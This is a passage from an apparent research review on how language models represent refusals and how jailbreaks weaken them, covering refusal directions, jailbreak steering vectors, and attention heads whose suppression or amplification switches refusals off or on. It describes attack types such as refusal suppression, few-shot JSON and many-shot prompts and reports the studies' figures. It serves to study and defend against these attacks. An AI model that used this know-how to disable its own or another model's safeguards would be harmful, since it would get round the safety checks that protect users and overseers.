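To find what distinguishes harmful from harmless requests inside a model, a researcher can average the activations for each group and subtract:

v = (average over harmful requests) − (average over harmless requests)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual requests. The difference v is a direction in activation space that points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. It can also reflect other differences between the two sets of requests. For example, if the harmful requests were longer, v would partly represent length.

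Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0.

A direction found this way is only a correlation, because it might represent something that accompanies refusals without causing them. To test for a cause, the researcher changes the activation h while the model runs:

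- Adding: h′ = h + m·v
- Removing: h′ = h − (h·u)u

Here m sets the strength and sign of the added vector. The vector u is v rescaled to length one, so the second formula removes the part of h that lies along v. If adding v makes a model refuse to give a cake recipe, then adding v is enough to cause a refusal. If the model answers harmful requests once v is removed, its refusals depended on that component. Any large disturbance can disrupt a model's output, so researchers usually repeat the test with a random vector of the same length.

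### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made this method central to the study of refusals with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests at the end of the prompt, and used the direction from the layer where it worked best. Removing this direction made models stop refusing, with little damage to their scores on standard tests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

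Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found that a cone of directions, rather than just one, can control refusals. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) still uses a single direction, but only as a first-order summary.

The end of the prompt may also be the wrong place to look. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 3B pairs of requests that differed only in a key word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded whether the model refused the harmless request. Across 40 pairs, copying had the strongest effect in the intermediate layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. The effect faded over the following tokens and recovered only partly at the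 last token.

The two attacks can affect the refusal signal differently because they put their text in different places. If an attacker puts rules after the request, those rules can't change the activations at the request's tokens, so any refusal signal that formed there is still intact when the model begins its reply. A fabricated dialogue comes before the request, so it can affect the signal as it forms.

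The main tests by Hu, Wang and colleagues included AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites a template around the request, but neither of the two attacks compared here. A detector trained to find the refusal signal across layers and tokens caught more than 97% of AutoDAN prompts, so text placed before a request doesn't necessarily erase the signal. A hundred harmful exchanges might still have a larger effect than a template.

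### Jailbreak vectors

Ball and colleagues applied the same subtraction to jailbreaks. They used 25 types of jailbreak, with the same 352 requests and four open models as in their comparison of success rates. For each type that worked well on a model, they recorded the middle-layer activation at the last token of the prompt with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over many requests. This gave 12 to 14 jailbreak vectors per model.

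The attacks looked different in one respect. When the researchers plotted the activation differences for individual prompts, the points grouped by type of jailbreak. On the two Vicuna models, the points for refusal suppression lay close to those for the list of style rules.

The vectors were fairly similar. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, far above the value for random directions. Ball and colleagues take this as evidence that the jailbreaks share a component.

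However, unrelated attacks could produce the same figures. Every jailbreak vector starts at the average activation for plain requests and ends at the average for one attack. If two attacks' averages are as far from each other as each is from the plain average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the two vectors is 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is 0.5. We should therefore expect a value of about 0.5 from two attacks that resemble each other no more than either resembles a plain request.

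### Subtracting one attack's vector from the other

The intervention is stronger evidence. Ball and colleagues chose 20 successful prompts of each jailbreak type, none of which they had used to build that type's vector. They subtracted one jailbreak vector at a time from the activations at every token. Averaged over all types, subtracting the refusal-suppression vector cut success from 100% to 0–5%, depending on the model. Subtracting the few-shot JSON vector cut it to 0–7%, and subtracting a random vector cut it to 57–71%.

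The paper's appendix gives the results for each pair of attacks. The table shows the percentage of the 20 prompts that still worked. The "Italian" vector is the difference between asking in Italian and asking in English, and it has no result on MPT.

| Vector subtracted | Attack in the prompt | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Few-shot JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
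| Random | Few-shot JSON | 65% | 70% | 15% | 5% |
| Italian | Few-shot JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Few-shot JSON | Refusal suppression | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Refusal suppression | 100% | 55% | 65% | 85% |
| Italian | Refusal suppression | 55% | 0% | 0% | – |

The two attacks look almost interchangeable, but the samples are small. The refusal-suppression vector completely stopped few-shot JSON, and the reverse worked nearly as well. However, an attack that still succeeded 14% of the time would fail on all of 20 prompts about 5% of the time.

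The few-shot JSON rows also don't show a special connection between that attack and refusal suppression. Every jailbreak vector the researchers tried, including the one for refusal suppression, reduced the success rate of few-shot JSON to zero on every model. On Qwen and MPT, the attack was so easy to disrupt that even a random vector nearly stopped it.

The Italian vector is the most useful control because asking in Italian rarely works as a jailbreak, with success rates of 4% on Vicuna 13B, 12% on Vicuna 7B and 1% on Qwen. Subtracting this vector still cut the success rate, averaged over all types of jailbreak, from 100% to 36% on Vicuna 13B, 15% on Vicuna 7B and 4% on Qwen. This suggests that the method removes more than what makes jailbreaks succeed.

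The way the vectors are built may explain this. Each is the average activation under an attack minus the average for plain harmful requests, so subtracting it pushes the activation towards that of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. That push could restore refusals regardless of what the attack had changed. On Qwen, it could account for nearly all of the effect. On the Vicuna models, most of the real jailbreak vectors did considerably better than the Italian one, so they probably contain something specific to successful attacks.

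Ball and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, adding jailbreak vectors while the models answered 70 plain harmful requests.

| Vector added | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | 83% | 87% | 73% | 41% |
| Few-shot JSON | 66% | 74% | 79% | 44% |
| Random | 3% | 19% | 0% | 19% |

Each attack evidently changes the model's activations, and adding that change as a vector is enough to weaken refusals without any of the attack's text in the prompt. This is the firmest result for the comparison, but it doesn't show that the two changes are the same, since adding either vector also moves the activation away from that of a plain harmful request.

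### A shared last step and different routes to it

Even if both attacks weaken the same refusal signal, they could do so in different ways. Restoring the signal might make the model refuse again in both cases, which would show that refusal depends on the signal but not how each attack weakened it.

Similarly, restoring the refusal signal would stop both an attack that made refusing count as disobedience and one that made another compliant answer the most likely continuation of the text. To tell these attacks apart, researchers have to examine the components that determine from the prompt what the model should do.

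Davidson and colleagues compared examples with instructions for the same harmless tasks. To find the attention heads that matter for examples, they first built uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers among the questions. In these prompts, they then replaced one head's output with its average output on normal prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For instructions, the uninformative prompts contained text of similar length and probability, such as passages from Wikipedia or instructions for another task.

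The top 20 heads by this measure were mostly different for examples and instructions. The effect of examples was concentrated in a few high-scoring heads, while the effect of instructions was spread across more heads.

Davidson and colleagues built function vectors from these heads and added them about a third of the way through the model. In the best models, the vector from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts that contained a question but no instruction. Adding the vector from examples usually improved accuracy further, which suggests that the two vectors contain different information.

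That evidence is weaker than it appears, because adding a second vector also makes the overall intervention stronger. When the researchers added the same vector twice, some models did about as well as they did with one of each vector.

They also built mixed vectors, choosing the heads using one kind of prompt and taking those heads' outputs from the other. All the mixed vectors worked less well than the originals. Heads chosen for instructions usually still worked tolerably with outputs from examples, while the opposite combination did worse. These results fit a partial overlap between the two mechanisms, since mixing should have made little difference if examples and instructions shared one mechanism.

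The few shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for the two kinds of prompt were also more alike. We would expect this if the model processes instructions and examples separately at first and combines the results later. If jailbreaks work the same way, different attacks would produce similar activations at the end of the prompt from different causes, which is compatible with the results of Ball and colleagues.

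However, none of these tasks involved a refusal, and Davidson and colleagues note that their method's failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists.

### Does the model still register the harm?

The competing-objectives account implies that an attacked model still detects the harm but answers anyway. If an attack instead prevents that detection, there may be no conflict to resolve. Ball and colleagues tested this possibility with a harmfulness vector. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words, then took the average difference in activations between the two sets at the last token. Adding this vector made Vicuna 13B refuse a request for help finding online gardening communities.

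They used the cosine similarity between this vector and an activation to measure how strongly the model represented a prompt as harmful. On a plain harmful request, the similarity rose sharply towards the end of the prompt. With most of the effective jailbreaks, it was much lower at that point. The drop was largest on Vicuna 13B and smallest on MPT.

The size of the drop in perceived harmfulness did not predict success. The two jailbreaks that lowered it most hid the request among unrelated writing tasks, and neither had the highest success rate. A role-play prompt that succeeded on 97% of requests with Qwen lowered perceived harmfulness relatively little. Few-shot JSON succeeded most often on MPT, the model with the smallest drops. These attacks therefore can't work only by lowering perceived harmfulness.

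Another problem with the measure is that the vector may represent the decision to refuse as much as the detection of harm. The researchers built it at the same place in the prompt where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction, and adding the vector caused refusals. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the prompt to reduce this problem, the drops became smaller on every model except MPT.

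Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to separate the two. They first identified the attention heads that a model needs in order to refuse. With those heads switched off, any remaining difference between harmful and harmless requests should reflect recognition of harm. For refusal, they used a double difference:

refusal ≈ (harmful, heads on − harmful, heads off) − (harmless, heads on − harmless, heads off)

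The second bracket removes any effect that the heads have on all prompts alike. In the early layers, the recognition and refusal directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In the deepest layers, the similarity approached the value for random directions. A model could therefore detect harm late in its processing without this causing a refusal.

The interventions clearly support this only on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models tested. Wu and colleagues added the recognition direction while the models answered 100 ambiguous but harmless prompts. Llama then gave 42% of them a harmful interpretation, Mistral 7B 74% and Qwen 2.5 7B 96%. Llama refused fewer than 10% of the prompts it had interpreted this way, while Mistral and Qwen each refused more than 90%.

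Adding the refusal direction also affected the models unevenly, raising refusals on one set of harmless requests from zero to 96% on Llama, 42% on Mistral and 18% on Qwen. In another test, strengthening recognition never produced a refusal, but the researchers had already switched off the heads needed for refusing.

These experiments show that a model can represent harm and refusal separately, so an attack could in principle change one without the other. They tested neither demonstrations nor explicit rules, so they don't show which representation a fabricated dialogue changes.

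### Signals that survive an attack

Yin and colleagues come closer to answering the question because their collection of attacks includes many-shot jailbreaking. They kept only pairs in which a model refused the plain request and complied with the attacked version. From about 10,000 candidates, this left 378 pairs on Llama 2 7B and 176 on Llama 3 8B. They pooled the many-shot attacks with attacks based on optimised suffixes and rewritten prompts, and gave no separate results for demonstrations. They name no attack based on explicit rules.

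They traced the refusal direction back through the earlier layers to see how much each attention head contributed to it. One group of heads, mostly in the earliest layers, contributed to the refusal signal on plain harmful requests but much less under attack. A second group, in the middle layers, contributed even more under attack.

Suppressing eight heads from the first group raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 0% to 95% on Llama 3 8B and 82% on Llama 2 7B. Suppressing about 20 random heads raised it only to 4% and 10%. Reaching a similar level on Llama 3 70B required suppressing around 40 heads. Suppressing a few of these heads can evidently prevent refusals, though Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only through them.

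During successful attacks, the signal's average strength in the middle layers was still 56% of its value for plain harmful requests on Llama 2 and 72% on Llama 3. The researchers call the remaining signal "robust harmful features" and conclude that attacks bypass safety training without erasing it. This would fit the competing-objectives account, in which the request still registers as harmful.

These percentages have two limitations. They are averages of absolute values, so a head that pushes towards compliance adds as much as one that pushes equally strongly towards refusal. The method also starts from the refusal direction, so it can't separate recognition of harm from a decision to refuse, as Wu and colleagues try to do.

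A detector built from the surviving signals is better evidence that useful information remains. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts, the detector scored 0.91 out of 1 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones using Qwen 7B's activations. Classifying prompts by whether the same model refused them scored 0.48, so the activations contained information about harm that the model's replies did not reflect.

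Demonstration attacks would need separate analysis even if there were enough successful cases. When Yin and colleagues attributed the signals to individual tokens, the words of the original request affected both groups of heads about equally, while the attack's added text suppressed one group and strengthened the other. In a many-shot prompt, that added text is full of harmful questions and answers, so a strong signal of harm at the end might come from those examples and be weak evidence of how the model represents the final request.

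The warning that protected Claude 2.0 after 205 compliant examples suggests that recognition can survive a demonstration attack, but that experiment measured only replies.

### What competes with refusal?

If a model detects harm and still answers, something must outweigh the push to refuse. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for that opposing influence in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their attack uses a short text that invites an answer. The models usually refused when this text was inside the user's message, but complied much more often when it came after the marker that closes the message. The attack resembles a prefill and involves neither demonstrations nor rules against refusing.

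The researchers compared the two versions to find the attention heads responsible, then switched off those heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made the attack more successful, and a continuation head if switching it off made the attack less successful. On Llama 2, they also multiplied the output of three heads of each type by five.

| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
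|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no change to heads | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| Three safety heads amplified | 4% | 16% | 16% |
| Three continuation heads amplified | 64% | 63% | 92% |

The two groups of heads do have opposite effects, which is the most direct evidence so far of the internal competition that *Jailbroken* proposed in 2023. But Deng and colleagues cut every reply off after 32 tokens, so a reply that began by agreeing and then refused might count as a successful attack.

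Safety heads also seem to do different jobs in the two models. The researchers asked each model to judge requests by accepting harmful ones and refusing harmless ones, so that recognising harm no longer meant refusing. Switching off the safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 identified from 89% to 52%, so these heads helped it to recognise harm. Qwen still identified 97% with its safety heads off. When the researchers amplified those heads fivefold, however, Qwen's rate fell to 45%, apparently because it refused even when a refusal meant that the request was harmless.

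An attack that disabled the safety heads would therefore impair recognition of harm in Llama 2 and mainly impair refusal in Qwen. Even if rules and examples worked the same way on one of these models, they might not on the other.

The test cannot show that "continuation heads" specifically continue text. Complying with a harmful request requires heads that follow instructions as well as heads that continue text, and switching off either kind could make the attack less successful. For the same reason, it is hard to say whether a fabricated dialogue works through text continuation or instruction following.

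Deng and colleagues also built a defence that strengthens the safety heads and counteracts the continuation heads. It reduced the attack's success on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11% on Llama 2 and from 36% to 9% on Qwen, while the same procedure with random heads made little difference. If the continuation heads were mainly responsible for following instructions, the defence should have damaged that ability in particular. Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 72.5% to 61.6%. But using random heads also lowered it, to 65.1%, and on Llama 2 random heads lowered the score slightly more than the chosen ones did.
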